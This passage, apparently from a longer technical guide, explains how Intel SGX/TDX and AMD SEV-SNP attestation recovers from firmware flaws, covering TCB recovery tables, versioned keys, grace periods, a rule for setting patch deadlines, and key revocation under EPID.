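| 10 February 2026 | Intel publishes the table for event 21 | Out of date | Up to date | Out of date | Up to date |
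| 1 March 2026 | A installs the newer TDX module | Up to date | Up to date | Out of date | Up to date |
| 12 August 2026 | Table 20 becomes the default | Up to date | Up to date | Out of date | Out of date |
| 10 February 2027 | Table 21 becomes the default | Up to date | Up to date | Out of date | Out of date |

For a year, a verifier using the default data would get the same result for both servers, although only A had fixed the flaw. Server B could keep passing until 10 September 2026, because a verifier that downloaded the default table on 11 August could use it for 30 days.

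The early data is also stricter for A, marking it as out of date for 20 days in August 2025 and 19 days in February 2026. A took that long to install each set of fixes. A verifier that immediately cut off every out-of-date machine would have cut off A, a fairly prompt operator, twice in seven months.

### Results other than "up to date"

Some flaws need more than new firmware, so a fully patched machine can still get a lesser result. Intel lists the causes.

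| Result | What it means | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | The machine has every fix in the table, and no known setting or software problem applies | Nothing |
| Configuration needed | The machine has every fix, but one of its settings leaves a known risk | The operator changes the setting |
| Software hardening needed | The machine has every fix, but the program in the enclave needs defences of its own | The developer adds them, although the result stays the same |
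| Configuration and software hardening needed | Both of the above apply | Both of the above |
| Out of date | The machine lacks at least one fix | The operator installs it and gets a new certificate if necessary |
| Out of date, configuration needed | The machine lacks a fix and has a risky setting | The operator does both |

Hyper-threading, built-in graphics and unlocked processor voltage control can all lead to a "configuration needed" status. A verifier that accepts only "up to date" would exclude an operator who leaves hyper-threading on for speed. Accepting "configuration needed" as well carries a known risk, but it doesn't mean accepting keys from firmware with an unpatched flaw.

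"Software hardening needed" is harder to act on. Intel's data can't show whether the program in the enclave has the defences it needs, so the verifier has to identify the build from the program's fingerprint and know which builds include those defences. If it rejects this result automatically, it will reject machines even when the operator and developer have done everything they can.

The meaning of a result can also change when Intel stops supporting a processor, because a machine with that processor eventually can't get a positive result under new tables, no matter what its operator installs.

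### When recovery goes wrong

The verification data Intel published for event 19 in May 2025 contained a mistake. Intel released the data partly to address Indirect Target Selection, a flaw that operators could fix on several processors by loading microcode from the operating system. But the data gave the best result only to machines that had loaded the microcode from the BIOS. Scott_R_Intel calls this "over-enforcing" in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* and attributes it to an oversight.

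Intel scheduled a correction for Ice Lake servers and some other processors for 8 August, almost three months later, with the rest to follow. Operators then had to fetch new certificates, and anyone with a stored copy of the data had to refresh it. The mistake affected only verifiers that had requested the early data or event 19 by number, not those using the older, less secure default data. The error did not let any unpatched machine pass, but it gave patched machines worse results than they should have received, and their operators had no obvious way to tell that the fault was Intel's.

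Intel's verification library, which many verifiers can use to check reports, also had a problem. Along with the main result, it returns a list of the advisories that apply to an out-of-date machine. Intel found that, from event 18 onwards, this list could leave out advisories about the TDX module. The main result was still correct, so a verifier that rejected every out-of-date machine was unaffected. But a verifier that tolerated certain minor advisories could accept a machine with a serious flaw if the list included only a minor advisory.

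For event 20, Intel worked around the problem by copying the missing advisories into another part of the data. The list was then complete when both the TDX module and the other firmware were out of date, but it repeated some advisories when only the other firmware was out of date, and it was still incomplete when only the TDX module was. Intel fixed the library itself in version 1.24 of its attestation software, released in late 2025, just in time for event 21. That event required only a new TDX module, so with the workaround alone, the list would have been incomplete for a server that had missed only that event.

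Some operators have also followed the procedure and still failed attestation. CLauverjat's *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery* describes a Dell server with Ice Lake processors that stayed "out of date" after a recovery. Its owners had installed the relevant BIOS updates, and its microcode was newer than the minimum that Intel listed, but its certificate still described an old TCB level. The certificate's version number for the enclave that uses the PCK was 11, while Intel's table required 13.

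The owners solved the problem with an SGX factory reset, a BIOS option that deletes the machine's SGX keys and makes it register as if it were new. After a restart, the result changed to the expected "software hardening needed". CLauverjat suspected a known microcode bug that could disable SGX during a recovery on these processors, but SGX had stayed on, so the cause remains uncertain. Intel's support article *Encountered Error* also recommends this reset, after installing the newest BIOS.

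Unlike an ordinary update, the reset destroys the enclaves' storage keys, so any data they have stored on the machine becomes unreadable. CLauverjat had nothing important stored there. An operator with important data would first need an enclave to move it to another machine, because nothing else on the server can decrypt it.

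## Recovering an AMD fleet: keys tied to the firmware version

AMD's first version of SEV could not recover from a stolen attestation key, because each chip's key was permanent. The chip computed its key from secrets AMD had fixed in the hardware, and new firmware did not change the key.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) studied the firmware of Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, and extracted this key. AMD had already fixed the flaws they used, but Naples processors still accepted older firmware signed by AMD. An operator could reinstall the old firmware, extract the key and then update again. Because the version was only a number signed with the key, the operator could then claim any version.

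Buhren and colleagues found that a key stolen from one processor was enough to attack customers on another, even one with no known flaws. They gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates, but AMD could not revoke certificates for keys it didn't know were stolen. They concluded that software alone could not repair Naples, and proposed a redesign that would let a machine return to a trusted state after a firmware flaw.

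AMD designed SEV-SNP, introduced in 2020, to make this possible. It starts with the Milan generation, so the earlier Naples and Rome generations have only the fixed key. Newer processors also keep a fixed key so that they can run virtual machines built for the older features, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. A customer who runs such a virtual machine on a new server still depends on a key that no update can change.

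### How the key follows the version

An SEV-SNP chip normally signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it computes from its root secret and its firmware versions. The calculation uses a chain of one-way functions, and Shen and Qin reverse-engineered the details for Milan.

Each updatable component has a version number from 0 to 255. The chip treats the root secret as the value for version 255 and applies a hash function *H* once for every version below that. The value for version *n* is

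*s*ₙ = *H*⁽²⁵⁵⁻ⁿ⁾(root secret),

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies *H*. Newer firmware therefore gets a value that the chip has hashed fewer times. For firmware at version 3, the number is 255 − 3 = 252.

| Version | Hashes from the root secret | Can version 3 firmware compute the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 251 | No, it would have to reverse a hash |
| 3 | 252 | This is its own value |
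| 2 | 253 | Yes, with one more hash |
| 0 | 255 | Yes, with three more hashes |

In the real calculation, the chip hashes the version 3 value once more, with a fixed prefix, before passing it on. The result starts the next component's chain. The chip also passes on the plain version 2 value so that newer firmware can compute older keys. On Milan, the bootloader's version comes first, then the SEV firmware's and then the microcode's, so a change in any of them produces a different VCEK.

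The chain helped AMD repair a flaw, disclosed in 2021, in Milan's boot ROM. This start-up code is built into the chip, so AMD could not remove the flaw from chips it had already sold. It also could not stop an operator from loading an old, vulnerable bootloader. Instead, AMD raised the bootloader's version number and stopped distributing the encrypted firmware on which the flaw depended. An attacker can still take control of a Milan chip by loading the old bootloader, but the chip then supplies only the value for the old version. Shen and Qin consider this repair cryptographically effective on its own.

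This scheme works only as long as attackers don't have the root secret. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of physical attacks on AMD's processors, described this weakness in the VCEK. Shen and Qin have since extracted Milan's root secret using software alone.

### Installing a fix and switching keys

As on Intel servers, an operator can install a fix through a BIOS update and a restart. For some fixes, the operator can instead load new SEV firmware or microcode while the server is running.

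AMD's February 2024 bulletin, *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*, offered both routes. One of the two flaws it covered could let a privileged attacker read stale data from other guests (virtual machines on a shared server). Whichever route the operator chose, the guest's owner could require the same minimum SEV firmware version, 20 on Milan and 18 on its successor, Genoa.

According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), each firmware image has a minimum version from which it can upgrade a server live, with guests running. If the server's firmware is older than that, the operator has to shut down SEV-SNP first.

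A live update is also provisional until the operator commits it, so the operator can roll back if something breaks. The chip tracks three versions: the current version is the one running, the committed version is the latest the operator has made permanent, and the reported version determines which key signs attestation reports. While an update is provisional, the signing key can't be for a version newer than the committed one.

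Suppose the operator of the rented server updates its SEV firmware from version 23 to 24.

| Step | Current version | Committed version | Version of the key that signs reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The operator loads the new firmware | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| The operator commits it | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| The operator sets the reported version back to give customers time to fetch certificates | 24 | 24 | 23 |
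| The operator removes the setting | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Committing also prevents a return to the earlier firmware through the live update command, according to the Linux kernel documentation (*The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*). An operator could leave the reported version at 23 indefinitely, but this wouldn't help a dishonest one, because a customer who required 24 would refuse the server.

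The same refusal can affect an honest operator. Red Hat's bug report *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* describes a Milan server on which Linux had loaded new SEV firmware during start-up. The firmware was at version 24, but the reported version was still 23, possibly because nobody had committed the update. A customer who required version 24 would have rejected the server even though it was running the new firmware.

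### Getting the new certificate

The server computes its new VCEK, so the operator doesn't have to register the server again, as many Intel servers require, but someone still has to fetch a certificate for the new key. Under AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2023), a client sends AMD's key service the chip's identifier and a set of version numbers, and the service generates the matching certificate on request. To do this for any chip and version, the service must be able to work out each chip's keys, so its security matters to every customer.

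An operator with 10,000 servers needs 10,000 new certificates after an update, and AMD may limit how quickly a client can request them. AMD therefore says customers can fetch certificates before it releases the firmware, by requesting them for version numbers that don't exist yet. But the same AMD document lists an error for any number above the latest version, so it is unclear whether this works.

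A cloud provider can also arrange with AMD to use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). The VLEK comes from a secret that AMD keeps for that provider, rather than from the chip's root secret. For each server, the provider requests the key material for a particular firmware version. AMD encrypts it so that only that chip can read it, and the provider loads it onto the server. After an update, the provider must repeat this on every server to get the VLEK for the new version.

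The VLEK is encrypted differently for each chip, but the key itself depends only on the provider and the firmware versions. A VLEK stolen from one server would therefore cast doubt on VLEK reports from all the provider's servers with the same firmware versions, while a stolen VCEK can be used to impersonate only one chip. Intel's old group signatures had a similar weakness to the VLEK.

### Who decides that a version is too old

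As with Intel, an old certificate stays valid after a new one is issued. AMD's certificates last seven years, and its key service also issues certificates for old firmware versions on request. Customers therefore have to know which versions are too old.

Intel marks outdated firmware versions in its signed tables. AMD's key service provides certificates and a list of revoked ones, but no such table. AMD publishes the minimum versions in its security bulletins, and each guest owner, or whoever runs their verifier, has to read the bulletin and enter the new minimum.

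AMD has no default table that lags a year behind, so a careful customer can refuse unpatched servers on the day the bulletin comes out. But a customer who does nothing will keep accepting them, whereas a verifier that uses Intel's default data will start refusing unpatched servers after about a year. AMD's approach also means that a single faulty table can't affect many verifiers at once, as one did in Intel's event 19, though each customer can make their own mistake.

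Such mistakes are easy to make because the numbers differ between processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, a bulletin from January 2026, requires microcode 222 on Milan but 71 on Milan-X, a variant of the same generation. A customer who set the minimum to 222 for both would reject patched Milan-X servers, while one who set it to 71 could accept vulnerable Milan microcode. AMD added these minimums to the bulletin only on 27 February, six weeks after publishing it. Until then, customers had to work them out from the longer microcode revision numbers.

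### BadRAM and EntrySign

Two recoveries from 2024 and 2025 show how much a customer may have to check. AMD's hexadecimal version numbers are converted to decimal here, so "0x18" appears as 24. For EntrySign, the attested microcode numbers come from the last two digits of the revisions in AMD's bulletin.

| | BadRAM | EntrySign |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's bulletin | 10 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
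| What was at risk | The integrity of a guest's memory | The confidentiality and integrity of a guest |
| EPYC server generations affected | Milan and Genoa, with their variants | Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin |
| Fix | New platform firmware and new SEV firmware | New microcode, plus new SEV firmware on some processors |
| Minimum on Milan | SEV firmware 23, with the memory check passed | SEV firmware 24 and microcode 219 |
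| Minimum on Genoa | SEV firmware 22, with the memory check passed | SEV firmware 23 and microcode 84 |

BadRAM exploited the size that a memory module reports to the processor. If the reported size was false, two addresses could lead to the same place in memory, known as aliasing, and an attacker could use one address to overwrite what a guest had stored at the other. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the attacker needed physical access, control over BIOS updates, or high privileges on a server whose memory modules did not meet the standard. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10.

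The fix includes a check for such overlaps, and a flag in the attestation report shows that the server has completed the check since its last reset and found none. A customer needs both the flag and the version number. The version number shows that the server has the right firmware, but not that its memory passed the check, and compromised old firmware could set the flag falsely. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their size information.

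EntrySign was more serious, with a rating of 7.2. Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors did not properly verify microcode signatures. Someone with administrator rights, such as the server's operator, could therefore load malicious microcode and defeat a guest's protection.

AMD fixed this with new microcode for all affected platforms. On some platforms, attestation reports showed the fix only if the operator also installed new SEV firmware. AMD told operators to update the BIOS and restart the server before relying on attestation to show the fix. The Milan server in Red Hat's bug report had the SEV firmware for EntrySign, but its microcode version was 213, below the required 219. A customer should therefore check both the SEV firmware version and the microcode version.

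AMD fixed Naples and Rome with microcode alone. These processors have no VCEK, so an operator could repair them but could not use a key tied to the new version to prove the repair to a customer. AMD added its newest core design, Zen 5, to the bulletin in April 2025. For Turin servers, which use Zen 5, the bulletin lists minimum firmware and microcode revisions but no attested version number for the SEV firmware.

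On Milan and Genoa, an operator who put off the BIOS update would also lose the fastest way to install later microcode fixes, which is to load them without a restart. Loading microcode this way requires a sufficiently new BIOS, and attempting it with an older one causes a processor fault.

### Checking a machine that may already be compromised

In its EntrySign bulletin, AMD said a guest could use its attestation report to verify that the server had the fix. Two days later, Bachmeyer (2025) asked how a guest could trust that check in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post on a security mailing list. An attacker who controls both the microcode and the hypervisor may also control everything the guest sees.

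He is right to doubt a check that runs inside the guest, because malicious microcode could make the guest's software accept a false report.

The customer can avoid this by checking the report on a different computer. The report's signature comes from the security processor, which is separate from the main processor cores and runs its own firmware. If the server has only SEV firmware 23, its security processor does not have the key for version 24, and malicious microcode on the main cores can't compute that key either. The customer should also hold back any secrets until the report passes.

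This does not fully answer the objection, because the attestation report also includes a microcode version, which the security processor has to obtain from somewhere. AMD requires a new BIOS and a restart, which gives the server a clean start, but its bulletin does not explain how the security processor would detect malicious microcode that reported a false version. A customer who relies on the microcode version is trusting AMD to have solved this problem.

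### A good report from a different machine

A genuine report can also mislead if the guest spends most of its time on another server. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) identifies this problem in a mathematical model of SEV-SNP. The analysis uses Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of events that would break a given security property. If Tamarin finishes the search without finding one, it has proved that the property holds in the model.

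The researchers tested 42 security properties and proved all but five. The failures came from live migration, in which a provider moves a running guest to another server without shutting it down. To make such moves seamless, AMD did not tie the messages between a guest and the firmware to a particular server. A guest could therefore request a report on one server and receive an authentic report that described another.

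Even if this were corrected, a provider could deceive the customer in a simpler way. It could run the guest on a vulnerable server, move it to a patched one just before the guest requested a report, and move it back afterwards. Each report would show up-to-date firmware, so the customer would think the guest had always run on patched servers. Paradžik and colleagues call this a back-and-forth migration attack.

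The attack would be especially useful during a recovery, when a provider has both patched and unpatched servers. The provider could patch a few servers, use them to obtain good reports for guests, and run those guests on unpatched servers the rest of the time.

The proposed remedy relies on the migration agent, a protected virtual machine that manages these moves. AMD's specification makes the agent responsible for enforcing a migration policy but does not define that policy. The researchers want AMD to define it and to warn customers how little the chip identifier and firmware version in a report prove when migration is allowed. The agent should never let a guest move to older firmware. In their model, the researchers used a simpler rule that both servers must have the same firmware version, which prevented the attack.

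They also considered giving the guest a new key for communicating with the firmware after each move. This would have fixed the five failures, but they did not recommend it because they could not see how to do it without restarting the guest.

The attacks remain theoretical. The researchers reported them to AMD but did not test them on hardware, because no open-source hypervisor supported live migration for SEV-SNP at the time. They did not claim that the attacks directly affected deployed systems. Their model left out firmware updates and the VLEK, and let each guest move only twice. The proofs therefore cover little of what happens while a server changes from one firmware version to another.

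A customer can avoid the migration problem by forbidding migration in the guest's policy. In the model, the corresponding properties all held for guests with this restriction. But the provider then can't move the guest to another server when a fix requires a BIOS update and a restart, so the customer has to accept an interruption each time.

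## Setting the deadline: how long unpatched machines stay trusted

Each verifier, for Intel and AMD chips alike, has to pick a day to stop accepting machines without the fix. Stopping on the day of disclosure cuts off honest operators whose board maker hasn't released an update yet, but waiting means accepting machines with a publicly known flaw. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma, because in SGX the developer of the enclave software makes the choice.

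### How long a fix takes to arrive

In the SGX.Fail survey, van Schaik and colleagues measured how soon honest operators could have installed a fix. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The release notes were inconsistent, so they searched the update files for Intel's microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first on a particular product to fix one of six flaws that undermine attestation.

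Van Schaik and colleagues calculated each manufacturer's median time from public disclosure of a flaw to the release of a BIOS update that fixed it. The median manufacturer took 52 days. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Individual products varied even more, since some had the fix before disclosure and others waited many months. Ordinary software gets fixes much sooner. In a study they cite, 78.8% of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

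The true median delay could be longer than 52 days, because the researchers counted only updates in which they found the fix and so left out products that never received one. It could also be shorter, because manufacturers sometimes delete old updates from their websites. If the first update with a fix had been deleted, the researchers would have dated the fix from a later one. They also had to trust the manufacturers' upload dates.

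A bigger limitation is that they measured when updates became available, not when anyone installed them. They had no way to check BIOS versions remotely and suspect that many machines never got the updates. Installing a BIOS update is usually manual, and the general advice is to do it only when necessary.

The survey also gives no separate figure for servers in data centres. A data centre may get updates earlier from its supplier and can install them on thousands of machines automatically, but it has to test them and restart servers running customers' work. A verifier for data centres should therefore treat 52 days as a rough starting point and ask their operators how long they need.

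For AMD, the survey has only a broader measure, which covers all microcode updates, not just security fixes. It is the time from an update's first appearance in any BIOS to its arrival on other products. The median was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. The slowest result was 1,043 days, for Lenovo's AMD products, but the researchers suspect their method exaggerated it. These figures are weak evidence about security fixes, though they suggest that AMD operators may need longer than Intel operators.

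Fixes can also arrive through the operating system. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the disclosure dates of the same six flaws with the dates of Microsoft's Windows updates.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Windows update | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Store Bypass | 21 May 2018 | 10 July 2018 | 50 |
| Foreshadow and its variants | 14 August 2018 | 21 August 2018 | 7 |
| MDS | 14 May 2019 | 14 May 2019 | 0 |
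| CacheOut | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 |
| CrossTalk | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 |
| PLATYPUS | 10 November 2020 | 10 November 2020 | 0 |

(CacheOut's first results had already come out in January 2020.) Windows users had half of the fixes within a week, but these updates didn't help machines that used Intel's older EPID attestation meet a deadline. Windows loaded the microcode too late during start-up to change the version that attestation reported, so they would still have looked out of date to a verifier.

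Newer Intel servers can attest to some fixes without a BIOS update, so the time operators need now varies from one TCB recovery to the next. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that event 21, in February 2026, required only a new TDX module on the affected processors. In event 20, six months earlier, four server processor families (Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids and Sierra Forest) each had at least one flaw that required a BIOS update. A verifier could reasonably have set a shorter deadline for event 21.

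Some machines may never get a fix. After a processor's end-of-servicing date, Intel stops providing updates to the broad market, although it may offer extended servicing for a fee. From the next recovery onwards, Intel adds an advisory label to its verification data for that processor. A verifier can use this label to distinguish machines that are late to update from those that no ordinary update will repair. A grace period doesn't help the latter unless their owners pay for extended servicing.

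Strict deadlines can cut operators off repeatedly because recoveries keep coming. Suppose Intel runs two a year, both requiring a BIOS update, and a verifier refuses unpatched machines from the day of disclosure. If the board maker takes 52 days to release each update, even an operator who installs it the day it appears would be cut off for 104 days a year. If the board maker takes 125 days, the total would be 250 days.

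### The ÆPIC Leak window

The ÆPIC Leak flaw, which became public on 9 August 2022, could expose enclave memory, including a machine's attestation key. Enforcement came late, so Intel's attestation service was still rating affected machines as trusted two months after disclosure. Intel had planned to change this by 7 March 2023.

Van Schaik and colleagues then told Intel that they had used the flaw to extract the Secret Network's master secret. They say Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some platforms, but left some popular servers and desktops until January 2023. The table compares these dates with the delays from the BIOS survey, assuming that manufacturers were about as fast as they had been with earlier flaws.

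| What happened, or would have happened | Date | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw becomes public | 9 August 2022 | 0 |
| Half of the median manufacturer's products have an update | 30 September 2022 | 52 |
| The Secret Network blocks new registrations | 4 October 2022 | 56 |
| Intel's revised date for some platforms | 29 November 2022 | 112 |
| Half of the slowest manufacturer's products have an update | 12 December 2022 | 125 |
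| Intel's revised date for other popular platforms | January 2023 | 145 to 175 |
| Intel's original latest date | 7 March 2023 | 210 |

Under Intel's original plan, verifiers would have accepted vulnerable machines for 210 days. The revised plan shortened this to 112 days for some platforms and to between 145 and 175 days for the others. Even 112 days was more than twice the median manufacturer's delay in releasing an update. But more than half of the slowest manufacturer's products might still have had no update by then, so the 112-day deadline could have cut off honest operators.

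As with SGAxe, Intel's trusted rating did not protect verifiers. To act sooner than Intel, a verifier had to identify vulnerable machines some other way. EPID reports included a group number, but Intel did not publish which processors and microcode versions each number represented, so the Secret Network needed Intel's help to work out which groups to block.

### From six weeks to twelve months

Intel originally offered grace periods because, under EPID, companies often relied on reports from SGX machines they didn't control, many of them anonymous. Intel explains in its attestation guidance that marking machines as out of date as soon as a fix came out could have denied service to a large share of a company's users before they had a chance to update.

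Every verifier that used Intel's attestation service was subject to the same grace period. Intel says in its article on grace periods that some software vendors wanted a longer one, some a shorter one and some none at all, while others wanted it to depend on their service. Intel chose a default that satisfied most of them, and later let vendors request the stricter results early.

By August 2023, verifiers that checked reports themselves with Intel's signed tables could request the new table on the day of disclosure. Those that didn't request it got it about six to eight weeks later, unless Intel postponed it. That was roughly how long the median manufacturer in the BIOS survey took to release updates for half of its products.

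The default delay then grew quickly. Beekman writes that valid tables used to be at most six weeks apart. For the recovery of 12 March 2024, Intel kept an older table valid for up to six months after disclosure. For the recovery of 12 November 2024, it extended this to twelve months, and it has kept that delay for events 19 to 21.

The length of the delay relative to the time between recoveries matters a lot. The table assumes two evenly spaced recoveries a year and a verifier that uses the default data.

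| Default delay | Time each year when at least one published recovery is not yet enforced |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Six weeks | 84 days |
| Eight weeks | 112 days |
| Six months | The whole year |
| Twelve months | The whole year, with two recoveries waiting at any time |

With a delay of six months or more, there is always a published recovery that the verifier doesn't enforce. Intel's actual dates were less evenly spaced. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, the default data did not yet require the fixes from events 19, 20 or 21. Few machines needed all three, and many of the flaws would not have exposed an attestation key. Still, an attacker could choose from three sets of published flaws when looking for a vulnerable machine that the verifier would still accept.

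Scott_R_Intel, the moderator who announced the twelve-month policy on Intel's forum, says its purpose is to "maximize customer choice and flexibility". Verifiers have more choice than under EPID, because they can request the early table. But Intel's original reason for a grace period is less convincing for data centres, because the owner of a home PC may not know that an update exists, whereas a data-centre operator can follow Intel's schedule and plan for it. A longer default mostly helps operators, and it most exposes verifiers who don't know they can request the early table.

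Beekman objected that a provider could supply the older table with its report and so delay security updates for twelve months without the customer being able to tell. His company, Fortanix, sells software that detects outdated tables, so it had a commercial interest in raising the problem. But Intel's response, the signed list of table numbers, supports the objection.

A provider can therefore no longer hide the delay from a verifier that checks the number. But someone has to add this check to existing verifiers and decide how old a table may be. Beekman advises customers who use an outside verification service to ask whether the service has done both, and to ask their infrastructure provider whether its patching programme meets their own deadline.

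A verifier can set its own grace period instead of using Intel's default, and Intel describes two methods. In the first, an organisation that runs its own store of verification data downloads the old data the day before the new data comes out, and keeps using the old data while updating its machines. This is easy, but the data normally expires after 30 days, and every application that uses the store gets the same grace period.

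The second method is to write a policy into the verification software. Intel's library reports the date of a machine's TCB level and the number of the table used in the check, so a company could give its payroll software two weeks' grace but allow none for the server that holds its encryption keys. The library can also accept expired data, which allows a grace period of more than 30 days, but the company then has to set its own end date because the expiry date no longer forces it to fetch new data. Intel's *Platform TCB* explains how customers of Intel's hosted verification service can write rules based on a machine's TCB status.

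### PowerDVD and the deadline that never came

CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, accepted out-of-date machines indefinitely. PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and the discs' copy-protection rules required it to stop if SGX wasn't working. Before playing its first such disc, a PC had to attest to CyberLink's server, which then sent it the decryption keys even if Intel's service reported that the PC lacked security fixes.

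Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract an attestation key from an unpatched Skylake processor. Foreshadow had been public for about four years, and Windows had included a fix for most of that time. With the stolen key, they got CyberLink's server to accept a program running outside SGX as a genuine enclave. The server sent them decryption keys, which they used to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux computer without SGX. They could have used the same keys to copy discs.

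CyberLink had a good commercial reason to be lenient. Many of its customers had probably never updated a BIOS, and a strict deadline would have stopped them from playing discs they had paid for. Buying a newer PC wouldn't have solved the problem, because Intel had dropped SGX from its 11th and 12th generation consumer processors. Some older PCs could no longer reach trusted status at all, so any deadline would have permanently excluded their owners. Van Schaik and colleagues expected CyberLink to go on accepting such machines.

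CyberLink set the deadline but bore little of the risk. A strict deadline would have lost it customers, while film studios stood to lose most from copied discs. When a verifier protects someone else's secrets, the owner of those secrets should have a say in the deadline.

Another way to limit the damage, besides a stricter deadline, was to divide PowerDVD's users into small groups, each with its own keys, as van Schaik and colleagues recommended. If a pirated film appeared, a tracing feature in the newer version of the copy protection could identify the group whose key had leaked, and CyberLink could revoke that key. Revocation would protect future discs, but an attacker could still use the old key on discs already in the shops.

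### A rule for choosing the date

A verifier can choose its deadline by comparing the daily cost of refusing unpatched machines with the daily risk of accepting them. This requires an estimate of three quantities:

- **Fix availability.** Let *a*(*t*) be the share of honest machines whose operators have had the fix long enough to install it by day *t*.
- **Ease of attack.** Let *p* be the chance, on any given day, that someone obtains what the verifier protects by using a forged report.
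- **Harm.** Let *H* be the total cost if that happens.

If *C* is the cost of losing every machine for a day, the verifier should start refusing unpatched machines on the first day when

*p* × *H* ≥ (1 − *a*(*t*)) × *C*.

The left side is the expected harm from one more day of leniency, and the right side is the harm from cutting off honest operators who could not yet have complied. The right side excludes operators who have had enough time to install the fix but haven't, because a later deadline would only reward their delay.

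Suppose losing the whole fleet would cost $100,000 a day. The probabilities and harms below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Situation | *p* | *H* | Expected harm per day | When to refuse unpatched machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can run software on a machine can attack it, and the secret is valuable | 1% | $50 million | $500,000 | Immediately, even if nobody has the fix yet |
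| The attacker needs administrator rights, and the secret is valuable | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 | When half of the machines could have the fix |
| The attacker has to open the machine, and the secret is easy to replace | 0.01% | $5 million | $500 | When 99.5% of the machines could have the fix |

In the second case, if the fleet's boards follow the median manufacturer's record and operators need two weeks to install an update, the deadline falls on day 66. In the third case, the condition may never hold if more than 0.5% of the machines are too old to get a fix, so the verifier should exclude those machines when it calculates *a*(*t*) and give them a separate final date.

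The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, and the verifier should base it on the least trusted person who can reach the machine. For example, requiring administrator rights would not have stopped a PowerDVD user, who owned the PC. The verifier should also raise the estimate if someone publishes working attack code, and this may bring the deadline forward.

The verifier has more control over *H*. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to use several separate keys instead of one master key, and to admit new machines by invitation while a flaw remains unfixed. A verifier can also stop sending new secrets to unpatched machines on the day of disclosure, but let them finish work that needs only the secrets they already have. In the second case above, if these measures cut the possible harm from $50 million to $5 million, the expected harm falls to $5,000 a day. The verifier could then wait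 until the fix is available to 95% of the machines before refusing the rest.

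## Revoking leaked keys and rechecking what was trusted before

A deadline limits how long a stolen attestation key stays useful, but the thief can use the key until then and keep whatever they obtained with it. A verifier therefore also has to block the keys it knows are stolen and decide what to do about the reports it accepted and the secrets it sent while those keys still worked.

### Three ways to make a stolen key useless

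The chip maker can revoke one key, revoke every key in a group or product line, or release new firmware with new keys and have verifiers refuse the old version.

| Method | What someone has to know | When it works | Effect on honest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one key | Which key leaked, or at least one signature made with it | Few keys have leaked, and someone has noticed | None with certificates. Under Intel's old group signatures, signing could become slower for the whole group |
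| Revoke a group or product line | Which machines share the flaw or the leaked key | Many keys have leaked, or the machines share one key | All of them lose access until they get new keys, or permanently if they can't |
| Change the version | Which firmware versions are vulnerable | A fix exists, keys depend on the version, and the root secret is safe | Every operator has to install the fix and get a new certificate |

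Revoking a single key requires more knowledge than other kinds of revocation, because the vendor must know which key was stolen, and a careful thief won't reveal that. With its Naples processors, AMD could revoke the keys that researchers handed over but not any that others had stolen in secret.

After a version change, verifiers refuse all of the old keys, so nobody has to know which ones leaked. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, describe replacing every key in a system as an extreme measure, justified after a major breach but too cumbersome for routine use. Intel's twice-yearly recoveries make it nearly routine for the processors they cover.

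A version change takes effect only when verifiers enforce it, so revoking individual keys is still useful during a grace period. It is also the only one of the three methods that can block a single known key thief without affecting anyone else.

### Why revocation was slow under anonymous signatures

EPID, the group signature scheme that SGX used until 2025, made revoking one key difficult because a signature didn't show which machine had made it. Most group signature schemes let a revocation manager trace any signature to its machine. EPID's designers, Brickell and Li, explain in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* that they decided against this because the manager could also have traced honest users without their knowledge.

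Every EPID signature instead contains a pair of values (*B*, *K*). The machine normally chooses *B* at random for each signature and computes

*K* = *B*ᶠ,

where *f* is part of its private key. Without *f*, nobody can tell whether two such pairs came from the same machine.

If Intel had the stolen key itself, it could publish the key's *f* on a list, which created extra work only for verifiers. A verifier would raise each new signature's *B* to the power *f* and reject the signature if the result was *K*.

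Often, though, Intel might have only a signature from a compromised machine, with its pair (*B*₁, *K*₁). A verifier can't compare this with a new signature, because the new one has a different *B*. Each machine in the group therefore had to prove that its own key would not have produced the listed pair, or in other words that

*B*₁ᶠ ≠ *K*₁.

The machine has to send the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that the two values differ, which reveals nothing else about *f*. If it sent *B*₁ᶠ for the verifier to check, the value would be the same every time and make the machine traceable, as Jeudy and Sanders point out. According to Intel's EPID documentation, a machine needed one of these proofs for every signature on the list.

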